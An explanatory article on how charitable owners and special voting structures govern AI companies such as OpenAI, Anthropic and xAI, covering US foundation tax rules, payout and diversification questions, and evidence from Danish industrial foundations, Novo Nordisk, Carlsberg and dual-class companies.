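Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. xAI had dropped that status by May 9, 2024, about ten weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The change became widely known only in August 2025, and Transformer still described xAI as a PBC that October.

xAI had no outside charity or trust whose consent it needed, so its own stockholders could approve the change. OpenAI could not do the same without the Foundation's approval. At Anthropic, public investors could not force such a change because the founders' special share has most of the general vote. A company's PBC status by itself lasts only as long as the people who control the votes want to keep it.

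### Ways round a lock that need no amendment

People can sometimes escape a charitable owner's influence without changing the charter, either by moving what makes the company valuable somewhere the owner has no rights or by making the owner's rights too damaging to use.

| Route | Example | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave together | OpenAI in November 2023 | No legal remedy; pay that staff earn over several years helps a little |
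| Licensing | Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models | Owner's consent for exclusive or long licenses, and for copies of the weights |
| Asset transfers | Selling a business in small pieces | Owner's consent once related transfers add up to a set amount |
| Dependence on a computing supplier | OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud | Several suppliers and flexible contracts; only a partial remedy |
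| New rules on who may serve | Magnum's nine-year limit at Ben & Jerry's | Eligibility rules in the charter that only the charitable owner can change |

Staff departures are the hardest to prevent. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and rival companies that promise not to hire each other's staff risk breaking antitrust law. Stock that employees earn over several years makes leaving expensive, but a rich competitor can replace that stock. A board can reduce the danger by explaining its decision early, having a respected replacement ready and avoiding a confrontation just before a share sale, but no charter can guarantee that the board will show this judgment.

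A license can give an outsider most of a model's commercial value while the company still owns the model. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that reach human level. Under the earlier agreement, OpenAI could have ended that access by declaring it had built artificial general intelligence. The new terms require an independent panel of experts to verify such a declaration. This protects Microsoft against a declaration made in bad faith, but OpenAI's directors lost a power they could have used alone. The Foundation's veto over sales of material assets might not cover such a license.

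Asset transfers are easier to control if the drafters plan for small ones. If a charity must consent to any sale of more than 5% of a company's assets, the company could still sell about a fifth of its business without that consent through five sales of 4% each. Counting all transfers to related buyers over two or three years as a single sale would close most of this loophole.

Dependence on a supplier can weaken an owner even if the supplier never makes a threat. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft was nearly twice the value of the Foundation's stake when the companies announced it. If the safety committee delayed a model for six months, OpenAI would lose revenue but still owe whatever its computing contracts required during that time. Larger fixed payments make a delay more expensive and harder for directors to support.

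A company can reduce this pressure by using several suppliers, which became easier for OpenAI when Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. It can also negotiate the right to postpone payments during a safety halt, and a promise that the supplier will not end service because a charitable owner has used its powers. Suppliers would charge for such terms, since they have to pay for chips and buildings whether or not the company uses them. Once a contract expires, the company's charter cannot make the supplier renew it.

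## Holding, selling and paying out a stake that has multiplied

A charitable owner that has kept its stake while the company's value rose steeply can be very rich but have almost no cash. Its wealth depends on one company for as long as it keeps the shares. Selling lets it pay for grants and spread its risk, but it gives up any later gains on the shares it sells and, if those shares carry votes, some of its influence.

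### A tripling or a 70% fall

Suppose a charity's stake has grown to $9 billion, and over the next five years the share price will either triple or fall by 70%. The charity can keep all its shares, sell a third of them or sell them all. For simplicity, assume it sells at the current price, pays no tax and earns nothing on the cash.

| Shares sold | Cash now | Total if the price triples | Total if the price falls 70% | Average at even odds |
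|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $27 billion | $2.7 billion | $14.9 billion |
| A third | $3 billion | $21 billion | $4.8 billion | $12.9 billion |
| All | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion | $9 billion |

If the stake is worth W, the charity sells a fraction s, and the price then changes by a multiple m, the charity ends with

W × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Selling nothing gives the highest average outcome as long as the chance of a tripling is above about 26%. An investor with plenty of other assets might decide on that basis alone.

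But a charity with no other assets should care more about the bad outcome. Its first billion dollars of grants will probably do more good than its tenth, because it funds the best projects first. Suppose it thinks that each doubling of its money does the same amount of good, whether from $3 billion to $6 billion or from $6 billion to $12 billion. If the two outcomes are equally likely, it should multiply them together for each choice and compare the square roots. That gives $8.5 billion for selling nothing, $10.0 billion for selling a third and $9.0 billion for selling everything. By this measure, holding every share is the worst of the three choices, and the best plan is to sell slightly more than half.

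If the charity has promised grantees $5 billion over the five years, it has to sell about 37% of its shares now to be sure of paying them.

An AI charity has one unusual reason to keep more of its stake, which is that if AI puts many people out of work, the need for its grants will be greatest when AI companies are worth the most. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran has called this kind of investment "mission hedging". It works much less well against accidents, because a disaster caused by the company's own model would crash the share price just as it increased the need for grants.

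### FTX's forced sale

FTX was not a charity, but its Anthropic shares show what selling early can cost an owner that can't choose when to sell. In 2024, its bankruptcy estate sold about two thirds of the roughly 8% stake for the $884 million that Smalera reports. It sold the rest a few months later, for a total of about $1.3 billion.

At the offering price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion. Even if later share issues had diluted the 8% stake to 4%, it would have been worth about $60 billion, more than 40 times what the estate received.

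The sale was still reasonable at the time. FTX's customers were waiting for their money, and the estate got more than twice the $500 million that FTX had paid. Holding shares in a young, unprofitable company would have risked the customers' repayment.

A charity can get into a similar position if it promises grants in dollars without setting cash aside, or borrows against its shares and has to repay the loan after the price has fallen. US law can also set a deadline.

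### The limit on owning a business

In 1969 Congress passed strict tax rules for private foundations. Critics had complained that rich families gave company stock to foundations they controlled, took the tax deduction and kept running the company, while little money reached charity.

One rule limits a private foundation's "excess business holdings". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guidance, a foundation generally can't own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever is owned by its "disqualified persons", insiders such as its directors, its large donors and their families. If the founder's family has 15% of the votes, the foundation can have only 5%. The combined limit rises to 35% if an unrelated outsider effectively controls the company, and a foundation may keep a stake of up to 2% in any case.

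A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift or bequest has five years to sell the excess. The IRS can grant another five years if the gift is unusually large or complicated. After that, the foundation owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and 200% if it still doesn't sell.

The deadline could force a foundation that owns part of a fast-growing company to sell before most of the growth has happened. Dilution helps because it lowers the foundation's percentage without a sale. Two funding rounds that each sell 15% of the company in new voting shares reduce a 25% stake to about 18%, which is under the limit if no insiders hold votes.

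A foundation can own any amount of non-voting stock, but only while its disqualified persons together hold no more than 20% of the company's votes.

### The Newman's Own exception

The actor Paul Newman co-founded the food company Newman's Own in 1982 and gave its profits to charity. When he died in 2008, the company went to his foundation, which had five years to give up most of it, later extended to ten. Congress created an exception in February 2018, a few months before the deadline.

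The exception lets a private foundation keep an entire company, but the conditions are strict:

- The foundation must own all the voting stock, and must not have bought it.
- The company must pay the foundation all its net operating income, after reasonable reserves, within 120 days of the end of the year.
- No large donor or member of a donor's family may be a director or employee of the company, and most of the foundation's directors must have no such family tie and no seat or office at the company.

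These terms suit a salad-dressing business that pays for its own growth, but not a company that needs outside capital, because investors could have neither votes nor a share of the profits. OpenAI would also fail the last condition, since nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on the company's board.

### The 5% payout rule

The other important rule requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of the value of its investments each year. It has until the end of the following year to comply. Grants and reasonable running costs count toward the total. Gifts of shares also count, at their market value, so a foundation with no cash can meet the requirement by giving stock to working charities.

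The delay can hurt the foundation if the share price collapses. A foundation whose stake averaged $10 billion in one year would owe $500 million by the end of the next. If the price had fallen 70% by then, the payment would equal a sixth of the stake's remaining value.

The rule doesn't stop a foundation from holding a large, concentrated stake for decades. The Lilly Endowment, one of the richest private foundations in the United States, still has most of its wealth in the drug company Eli Lilly. Its stake of about 10% is well under the 20% limit, so the endowment can keep the shares as they rise in value, as long as it pays out the required 5%. But it doesn't control the company, and owners that want control are the most likely to exceed the limit.

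### The duty to diversify, and Hershey

Every charity, whatever its tax status, has a duty to invest prudently. Nearly every state has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that, because of special circumstances, not diversifying would serve its purposes better. The directors may consider, among other factors, whether an asset has special value to the charity's mission.

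A stake that gives a charity influence over a powerful technology could well qualify. But the directors have to make that decision deliberately and review it, because having always owned the shares would be a poor defense if they fell 70%.

The Hershey Trust shows how hard it can be to follow this duty when an owner's wealth and control depend on the same shares. Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, left his fortune in trust for a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust had more than half of its assets in Hershey Foods. It owned about 31% of the company and, because some of its shares carried ten votes each, held about 77% of the votes. An official in the Pennsylvania attorney general's office had encouraged the trustees to consider diversifying.

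The trustees could have sold some shares on the market and kept control with the rest. They decided instead to look for a buyer for the whole company, because a buyer would pay extra for control. The chewing-gum company Wrigley eventually offered about $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, compared with about $62.50 before news of the sale. The difference was worth more than $1 billion to the trust.

Workers and residents of Hershey protested because they feared that a new owner would close factories, and many alumni of the school joined them. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, even though it followed from his own office's advice. In early September a judge temporarily blocked it. Two weeks later the trustees voted 10 to 7 to turn Wrigley down, and Pennsylvania soon passed a law that made it harder to sell control.

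In 2008, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that abandoning the sale had cost Hershey's stockholders about $2.7 billion, of which the trust lost about $850 million. They treated the trust's loss as a loss to the school, whose pupils were the trust's only beneficiaries. Defenders of the court's decision thought the trust also owed something to the town that Hershey had built. A charity with a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity would find this dispute even harder to settle, because almost anyone could claim to be a beneficiary.

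The OpenAI Foundation can sell its ordinary shares and keep control, so it doesn't face the same choice. But it can't collect the kind of premium Wrigley offered, because a buyer of those shares gets no say over the board.

### Why the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation

A public charity is exempt from both the 20% limit and the payout rule. Schools and hospitals qualify as public charities because of what they do. Many other charities qualify by showing that the public provides enough of their support, normally at least a third over five years.

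The OpenAI Foundation claims to be a public charity. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025, states that the organization is not a private foundation and includes a completed schedule for publicly supported charities. It reports $7.7 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024 and $1.2 million in interest and similar income. All the gifts counted as public support, which made up 86.75% of total support.

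This calculation excludes the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, because neither a rise in the value of shares nor a gain from selling them counts as support. The Foundation, the largest charity in the country, therefore bases its status on gifts worth less than a ten-thousandth of the value of its shares.

The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. Some commentators had suspected that the recapitalization turned it into a private foundation. Aprill also raises concerns about some of the rules that apply to both kinds of organization.

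The status may be harder to keep once the Foundation starts to diversify, because dividends and interest do count toward total support. With the same gifts as in 2020–2024, about $14 million more in investment income would have taken public support below a third of the total. If the Foundation sold $25 billion of stock and put the money in bonds paying 4.5%, it would earn $14 million in less than five days.

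To keep public support above a third of its total support, the Foundation would then need more than $560 million a year in public support. Gifts from OpenAI's business would help little, because any one private donor's gifts count in full toward total support but count as public support only up to 2% of that total. A more lenient test, for charities that can show they seek public donations, still requires 10% public support, or about $125 million a year. The Foundation might qualify on some other basis, and its lawyers would surely look for one before a large sale. Until they find one, the tax rules give its directors a reason to keep shares in a company that reinvests its money.

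Losing the status would be expensive, since five percent of a $275 billion stake is almost $14 billion a year. The 20% limit would be an even bigger problem, because the tax regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. By that measure, the share that lets the Foundation appoint OpenAI's board gives it nearly all the votes. The Foundation would still be far over the limit if it sold every ordinary share, so it would eventually have to give up control of the board.

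### Assets of $167 billion and grants of $41 million

The New York Times made the Foundation's tax filing for 2025 public in a report on December 1, 2026. The Foundation reported $167 billion in equity and share rights at the end of 2025. According to the excerpt in Slashdot, that is more than Harvard University, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation each have.

It gave away about $41 million that year, to more than 200 organizations. Under the 5% rule, a private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out about $8.4 billion, roughly 200 times as much.

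The comparison is a little unfair to the Foundation. It began 2025 with $14 million, received its new shares only at the end of October, and would have had until the end of 2026 to make the payment. It had also been generous when it was small. OpenAI reported $7.6 million of grants in 2024, more than a third of the nonprofit's net assets at the start of that year.

Nearly all of the 2025 money went out in one round. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes $40.5 million in unrestricted grants, announced that December, for work such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. PICO California, a network of community organizers that belongs to a coalition critical of OpenAI, received $450,000 with no special limits on its advocacy. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, called the grants "an embarrassingly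 small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

The pace of giving rose in 2026. Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars. The full $1 billion is large by most standards but only 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

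The OpenAI Foundation's largest promise, $25 billion for health research and AI resilience, equals three years of 5% payouts on $167 billion. OpenAI declined to give The Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline. The commitment would come to $5 billion a year over five years, a budget few charities in the world could match, or $1 billion a year over 25 years, about what the Foundation has just approved in eight months.

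### Why the shares are hard to sell

The Foundation's shares do not trade on an exchange, so to sell a third of its stake it would have to find buyers for about $90 billion of stock, more than four times what OpenAI is now seeking from private investors. A large sale would compete with the company for the same investors' money, and buyers might suspect that the directors were selling because they knew of problems at the company.

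A stock exchange listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares, but not immediately. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell for about six months after an offering. After that, US securities rules generally limit a controlling owner's ordinary market sales in any three months to 1% of the company's shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. At 1% a quarter, the Foundation would need about five and a half years to sell its 22%, though it could sell faster through a registered offering. Its directors would also have to avoid trading on what they learn in OpenAI's boardroom, which they could do by setting a schedule of sales in advance.

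These obstacles keep the Foundation from selling everything soon, but they do little to justify small grants. OpenAI's employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to investors in October 2025, when the company was worth less than half as much. The Foundation could also give shares directly to other charities, if the company allowed the transfers.

Waiting to sell has paid off so far. If the Foundation had sold $8.4 billion of shares at the end of 2025, it would have missed a gain of about $8 billion by November 2026. A patient donor could reasonably prefer $16 billion of grants now to $8 billion a year ago.

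But as long as the directors expect the price to keep rising, they can use that reasoning to put off the grants for another year. People who are ill now can't wait for the next funding round, and research on reducing AI's risks is worth much more before the most powerful systems arrive than after. The price may also fall, and the EyesOnOpenAI coalition plans to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI turns out to be a bubble.

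The Foundation could cover the whole $25 billion commitment by selling about 9% of its shares at the November 2026 valuation. It would still own about 20% of OpenAI and appoint the company's whole board. Selling seems clearly better than leaving the commitment exposed to a crash in the share price, provided that the lawyers can solve the problem of investment income. Critics doubt that the Foundation's present directors will sell voluntarily, because most of them also sit on OpenAI's board and a sale might lower its share price.

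Following a precedent from California would separate the two roles. When nonprofit health insurers there became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state required them to preserve their charitable assets for the public. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundations this created, such as the California Endowment, were governed separately from the companies that had produced the money. Separate directors can sell when a sale is good for the charity. But an independent OpenAI Foundation would also have to control the company, which those foundations were not meant to do with the insurers.

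### Anthropic's choice of an LLC

Anthropic gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of why it wants the Public Benefit Fund to be flexible. It has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing the problem, but thinks the pace of progress may call for bolder measures, possibly including direct payments to affected workers.

A tax-exempt charity can help people who are poor or in distress, but paying every worker in an occupation that AI has disrupted, including those who are still well off, might not count as charitable. An LLC can make these payments whether or not they count as charitable.

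The form also exempts the fund from the rules for private foundations. A private foundation with $70 billion of Anthropic shares would have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year, while the fund has no legal minimum or deadline for paying out. A foundation might also have run into the 20% limit. Although the fund's shares carry no general vote, a foundation would have to count its insiders' votes toward that limit, and the fund's first managers include three of the co-founders who control Anthropic's special voting share.

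The tax disadvantages are smaller than for a rich individual who gives through an LLC. US tax law normally treats a wholly owned LLC as part of its owner, and a company generally pays no tax when it sells its own stock, so the fund could probably sell its shares without owing tax. Anthropic can deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income in a year, but the deduction is worth little to it for now because it has been losing money.

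The LLC's flexibility makes it attractive, but it also means the fund doesn't have to give anything away. A private foundation that paid out too little would owe the IRS 30% of the shortfall, while Anthropic could leave the shares in the fund for thirty years without owing a penalty. Anthropic could remove most of this concern by setting its own minimum payout, perhaps at 5%, a rate American charities already know how to work with.

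## What older foundation-owned and dual-class companies show

OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures are too new to show whether a charitable owner can keep a very valuable company for decades. Danish foundations have done so since the nineteenth century, and several studies compare their companies with others. American companies whose founders hold extra votes provide evidence on how owners behave when their votes greatly exceed their share of the value.

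### The Danish industrial foundation

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that controls a business. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) prefer the term "enterprise foundation", which they define as a self-governing entity without owners. Typically, a founder near the end of his career gives the foundation his shares, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. He picks the first directors, who generally choose their own successors. Hansmann and Thomsen report in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2018) that these foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the shipping line Maersk.

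Foundations that own companies usually put the company ahead of charity. The Danish Hempel Foundation owns a paint maker. Under its charter, the directors are to secure the company's future first and support good causes from the remaining profits. Danish law doesn't require an industrial foundation to give anything away.

In Denmark, a state regulator checks that the directors follow the law and the charter. It can replace them for gross violations, and it receives audited accounts that must disclose any deal involving a conflict of interest. It cannot overrule a business decision or remove directors because profits are low. The United States has no similar agency, so some of Denmark's success may depend on a safeguard that the American structures lack.

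### Survival, profit and risk

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 others. It estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting more than 40 years, while the others had a 10% chance.

Part of this advantage comes from how foundations acquire companies. A typical founder might hand over the company when it is about 30 years old, so companies that failed young seldom appear in the foundation group. But the gap persists among older companies. Of those that reached the age of 30, 80% of the ordinary companies were gone by the age of 60 (about 5.2% a year), compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones (about 1.2% a year).

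The researchers counted a takeover as the end of a company, like a bankruptcy. A foundation that turns down every bidder will therefore do well on this measure, even if a sale would have been better for everyone involved. The result is good evidence that foundation ownership prevents takeovers but much weaker evidence that it is worth having. Founders may also choose foundations for companies that are already stable. Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely to close or merge than family-owned ones.

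Foundation-owned companies also borrow less. Owners' capital paid for 52% of their assets on average, compared with 42% at other companies. Borrowing less makes a bad year easier to survive but leaves less money for expansion. Among large companies, the foundation-owned ones scored slightly lower on an index of long-term investment.

Foundation-owned companies earn about average profits. Hansmann and Thomsen report that their return on equity from 1982 to 2008 was similar to that of family-owned companies and companies with many small owners, and that their earnings varied less. Standard economic theory predicts worse results, because outsiders cannot vote out a foundation's directors and the directors receive a fixed fee, averaging about $13,000 a year. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* tested the same question with stock-market data for 1996 to 1999, and Hansmann and Thomsen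 cite its results as evidence that foundation-owned companies did about as well as others.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these comparisons. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable ordinary companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the data. A shortage of capital can also make a company look more efficient than it is. If it can afford only the best three of ten good projects, it will earn a higher average return than a rival that funds all ten, but make less money in total.

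In *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund their research. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a later grant to Thomsen of about 1 million Danish kroner (roughly $160,000). Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers with funding from the kind of institution they study, though this doesn't make the numbers wrong.

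### Distance between the foundation and the managers

Some foundations do much better than others. To find out why, Hansmann and Thomsen examined 110 foundation-owned companies between 2003 and 2008. They gave each company a point for each of these features:

- The foundation's board shares no more than two directors with the company's board.
- Private investors own some of the company.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
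- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation has its own office.
- The foundation's charter has a general charitable purpose.

A company could score at most five, because its outside shares could not be both private and listed. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5%. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, an earlier paper, offers the explanation that distance from the managers lets a foundation's directors see the company as an outside owner would.

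Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Returns were highest when at least one but no more than a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. One or two shared directors can keep a foundation informed without leaving most of its board to judge their own work.

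Hansmann and Thomsen warn that the difference is too large for governance alone to explain, since a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office or attract outside investors. They tried to test which came first, using scores and profits from 1998. A company's score that year predicted its profits in 2003–2008, but its profits that year did not predict a higher score later. However, scores changed so little over time that Hansmann and Thomsen could not show that a company improved after its own score rose.

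Higher-scoring companies also changed their chief executives more often. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a change in a given year by about 1.6, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low.

Denmark's foundation-owned banks had the opposite arrangement. A 1988 law let savings associations become companies under the control of foundations, and required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board too. Only 6 of the 17 that converted survived to 2009. Some of the 17 failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and an investigation partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011.

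Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors (82%) sit on the company's board, a share far above the range that worked best in Denmark. Anthropic's trust shares no members with the company's board, so its trustees may know too little about the company. These studies measured profit rather than safety, but safety is harder to measure, so directors who struggle to judge their company's profits are unlikely to be better at judging its safety.

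### The Novo Nordisk Foundation's rise and fall in wealth

The Novo Nordisk Foundation is the closest precedent for a charitable owner whose shares suddenly multiply in value. It controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings has 28.1% of the drugmaker's shares and 77.3% of the votes, according to its *Performance Report 2025* (2026).

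Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* explains how Novo Holdings has a larger share of the votes than of the stock. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which have ten votes each, while the B shares that investors buy have one. The Foundation must also keep control of Novo Nordisk and of Novonesis, which makes enzymes and microbes for industry.

Demand for weight-loss drugs raised the value of Novo Holdings' assets by 60% in two years, and a collapse in Novo Nordisk's share price then erased the whole gain.

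| Year-end | Total assets at market value | Income from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | DKK 697 billion | DKK 14 billion |
| 2022 | DKK 805 billion | DKK 14 billion |
| 2023 | DKK 1,114 billion | DKK 19 billion |
| 2024 | DKK 1,060 billion | DKK 23 billion |
| 2025 | DKK 694 billion | DKK 15 billion |

Novo Holdings' assets fell from about $160 billion to $107 billion in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026). Novo Nordisk's shares returned −46.6% that year.

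Diversification limited the Foundation's losses. Since 2000, Novo Holdings has built up a portfolio of other companies, bonds, property and infrastructure, which was worth about DKK 229 billion at the end of 2024. This portfolio returned 2.5%. If that money had also been in Novo Nordisk shares, the Foundation would have lost roughly another DKK 107 billion.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* shows that new grant awards rose from DKK 8.8 billion in 2021 to DKK 10.9 billion in 2025, the year Novo Nordisk's share price crashed. Over the same period, the amount paid out rose from DKK 4.8 billion to DKK 7.7 billion (about $1.2 billion).

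The Foundation could do this partly because it had given away so little of its wealth in the good years. Under the American 5% rule, a private foundation with similar assets would have to pay out about DKK 44 billion for 2025, nearly six times what the Foundation paid. By being cautious, the Foundation spared grantees a sudden cut, but it also kept hundreds of billions of kroner in shares that later lost much of their value. Selling more near the peak could have paid for decades of grants at the 2025 rate without ending the Foundation's control, as long as it sold B shares or other assets and kept its A shares.

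The company's share buybacks give the Foundation cash without reducing its percentage stake. When Novo Nordisk buys back its own shares, the total number falls, so an owner that sells nothing owns a higher percentage. Novo Holdings sells enough shares into these programs to stay at about 28%. It gained DKK 10.1 billion this way in 2024. BioSpace reported that Novo Nordisk suspended its buybacks in 2025, which reduced that income just as the share price fell.

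This arrangement suits a company with more cash than it needs. AI companies are issuing shares rather than buying them back, so the OpenAI Foundation can't yet do the same. But it could set money aside for future share issues, as the Danish foundation also does.

### A board replaced in six months

In 2025 the Foundation also used its votes to replace most of the company's board. In May, after talks between the two boards' leaders, the company announced it would replace its chief executive. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the Foundation and had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer.

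Novo Nordisk's board and the Foundation then disagreed about how much the board should change. The company's chair, Helge Lund, said in Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* that the board wanted to add selected skills while keeping some continuity, but that the Foundation wanted a more extensive change. Because the Foundation controlled most of the votes, the board decided to call a stockholder meeting instead of resisting.

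Novo Nordisk (2025) announced in October that Lund, his vice chair and five independent directors would leave. The only stockholder-elected director who stayed was Kasim Kutay, the head of Novo Holdings. Four employee-elected directors also stayed. On November 14, the stockholders made Sørensen chair. Fortune (2025) quoted an observer with nearly 20 years' experience who could not recall such a large shake-up at once, especially at a company that size.

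A 28% stake was therefore enough for the Foundation to remake the board of one of Europe's largest companies. OpenAI's nonprofit had the same legal power over its company in 2023 but lost. One likely reason is that Novo Nordisk would have kept its patents and factories if its managers had left, while OpenAI's staff could have rebuilt most of its business at Microsoft.

But the Foundation stepped in because the company was growing too slowly. BioPharma Dive reported that Sørensen blamed the board's pace for Wegovy's lagging growth, which had led to large layoffs. Other investors also wanted faster growth. A foundation that replaced directors to slow a company down would have to act against investors' interests, and this case doesn't show what would happen then.

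The Novo Nordisk Foundation acknowledges that Sørensen's chairing both its board and the company's conflicts with the group's governance principles, and says he will leave the company's board within two to three years. He told investors that this arrangement was "not at all" the governance the Foundation wanted for the future, according to BioSpace. Keeping its distance from the company helps a foundation in normal times, but may make it slow to notice a crisis, and it may give up that distance when it steps in.

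### Carlsberg's choice between money and votes

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. The foundation's charter long required it to own at least 51% of the company's capital, which severely limited how much money Carlsberg could raise from other investors.

If an owner with a fraction f of a company must keep at least a fraction m, and buys no new shares, the company can sell at most this fraction of itself:

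1 − m ÷ f

The Foundation's stake was only slightly above 51%, so Carlsberg could sell almost no new shares to outsiders unless the Foundation bought about half of every issue. In 2007 the Foundation changed its charter so that it had to hold only 25% of the capital, as long as it kept at least 51% of the votes. Carlsberg could then sell new shares amounting to about half of the enlarged company, by the same formula.

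Carlsberg used nearly all of that room the following year. It doubled its number of shares to raise about DKK 30 billion for its part in buying the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle with Heineken. The Foundation bought some of the new shares and ended with about 30% of the capital. The Foundation kept about three quarters of the votes because most of its shares had ten times as many votes as the new ones.

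The purchase gave Carlsberg full control of Russia's largest brewer, which the Russian state seized in 2023. Even so, the charter change achieved its purpose by removing a minimum that restricted growth while keeping the one that protected the Foundation's control.

The OpenAI Foundation owns 22% of OpenAI and has no minimum stake. If OpenAI's charter required the Foundation to keep 20%, the company could sell only about 9% of itself before the Foundation had to start buying shares. OpenAI sold more than that in its March 2026 round.

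Carlsberg's share issue was unusual among foundation-owned companies, which mostly pay for growth out of their profits. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership doesn't suit every company, because the company needs enough cash flow to finance much of its expansion. The Danish evidence therefore comes largely from companies that seldom needed large sums from investors, and it is little help in judging whether a lock would survive the pressure OpenAI and Anthropic have faced.

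### Why a wide control gap can weaken incentives

Dual-class companies have at least two kinds of stock with different voting rights, usually so that the founders can keep control after selling most of the company. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

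The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case against letting this last forever in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). Suppose a founder who controls a company owns a fraction α of its value. He can choose a plan that costs the company L but brings him a private benefit B, such as keeping his job. The plan makes him better off whenever

B > α × L

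For example, a bidder offers $1 billion more than the company is worth under its founder, but would replace him. He values his job at $100 million. If he owns 30% of the company, his share of the extra money is $300 million, so he should sell. If he owns 3%, his share is only $30 million, so he should refuse, even though the other owners lose $970 million. Refusing is better for him when his stake is below 10%, which is the value of his job (B) divided by the extra $1 billion (L).

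In a 2019 article, Bebchuk and Kastiel found that in most of the dual-class companies they studied, a controller could hold less than 10% of the company's value without losing control. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders could keep a majority of the general vote with about 0.2% of its value.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also argue that a founder's skills can fade or become less relevant. Their leading example was Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom with about 80% of the votes and 10% of the value. He was still in control in his nineties, when former associates went to court over whether he was mentally competent. A founder has little reason to give up control, because he would lose all the private benefits of control but receive only a small part of any increase in the company's value.

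### Valuations after the early years

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class companies. Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they went public, but this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely found that dual-class companies' profit margins, innovation and productivity also declined relative to other companies' as they aged.

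Ritter's figures are consistent with dual-class companies having an early advantage. In the three years after going public, dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 returned about 19 percentage points more than comparable stocks, and single-class ones returned 2.4 points less. But three years is too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, which is mainly about what happens after the founder's best years.

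In a more direct test of the control gap, Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick (2010) found that American dual-class companies tended to be worth more when insiders had a larger economic stake, and less when insiders held more of the votes.

These findings led to proposals for sunsets, which end a dual-class structure after a set period. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggested perhaps 10 or 15 years, unless stockholders unconnected with the controller vote for an extension. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other investors, prefers seven. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared 157 dual-class companies that had gone public over the previous 15 years. Those with and without sunsets had similar valuations soon after going public, but from seven years onward, investors valued the companies without sunsets significantly less. Companies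 choose whether to adopt a sunset, though, so the gap may partly reflect a greater willingness among more confident or better-run companies to accept one.

A fixed date is also a crude way to end control. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon argue that nobody can predict when a structure will stop being useful, and that a founder facing a deadline might make short-sighted decisions to win the vote or profit before losing control. For a charitable owner, a deadline would also hand the company to the investors whose influence the structure was supposed to limit. A 2035 deadline, for example, might arrive just as an AI company was making its most dangerous decisions.

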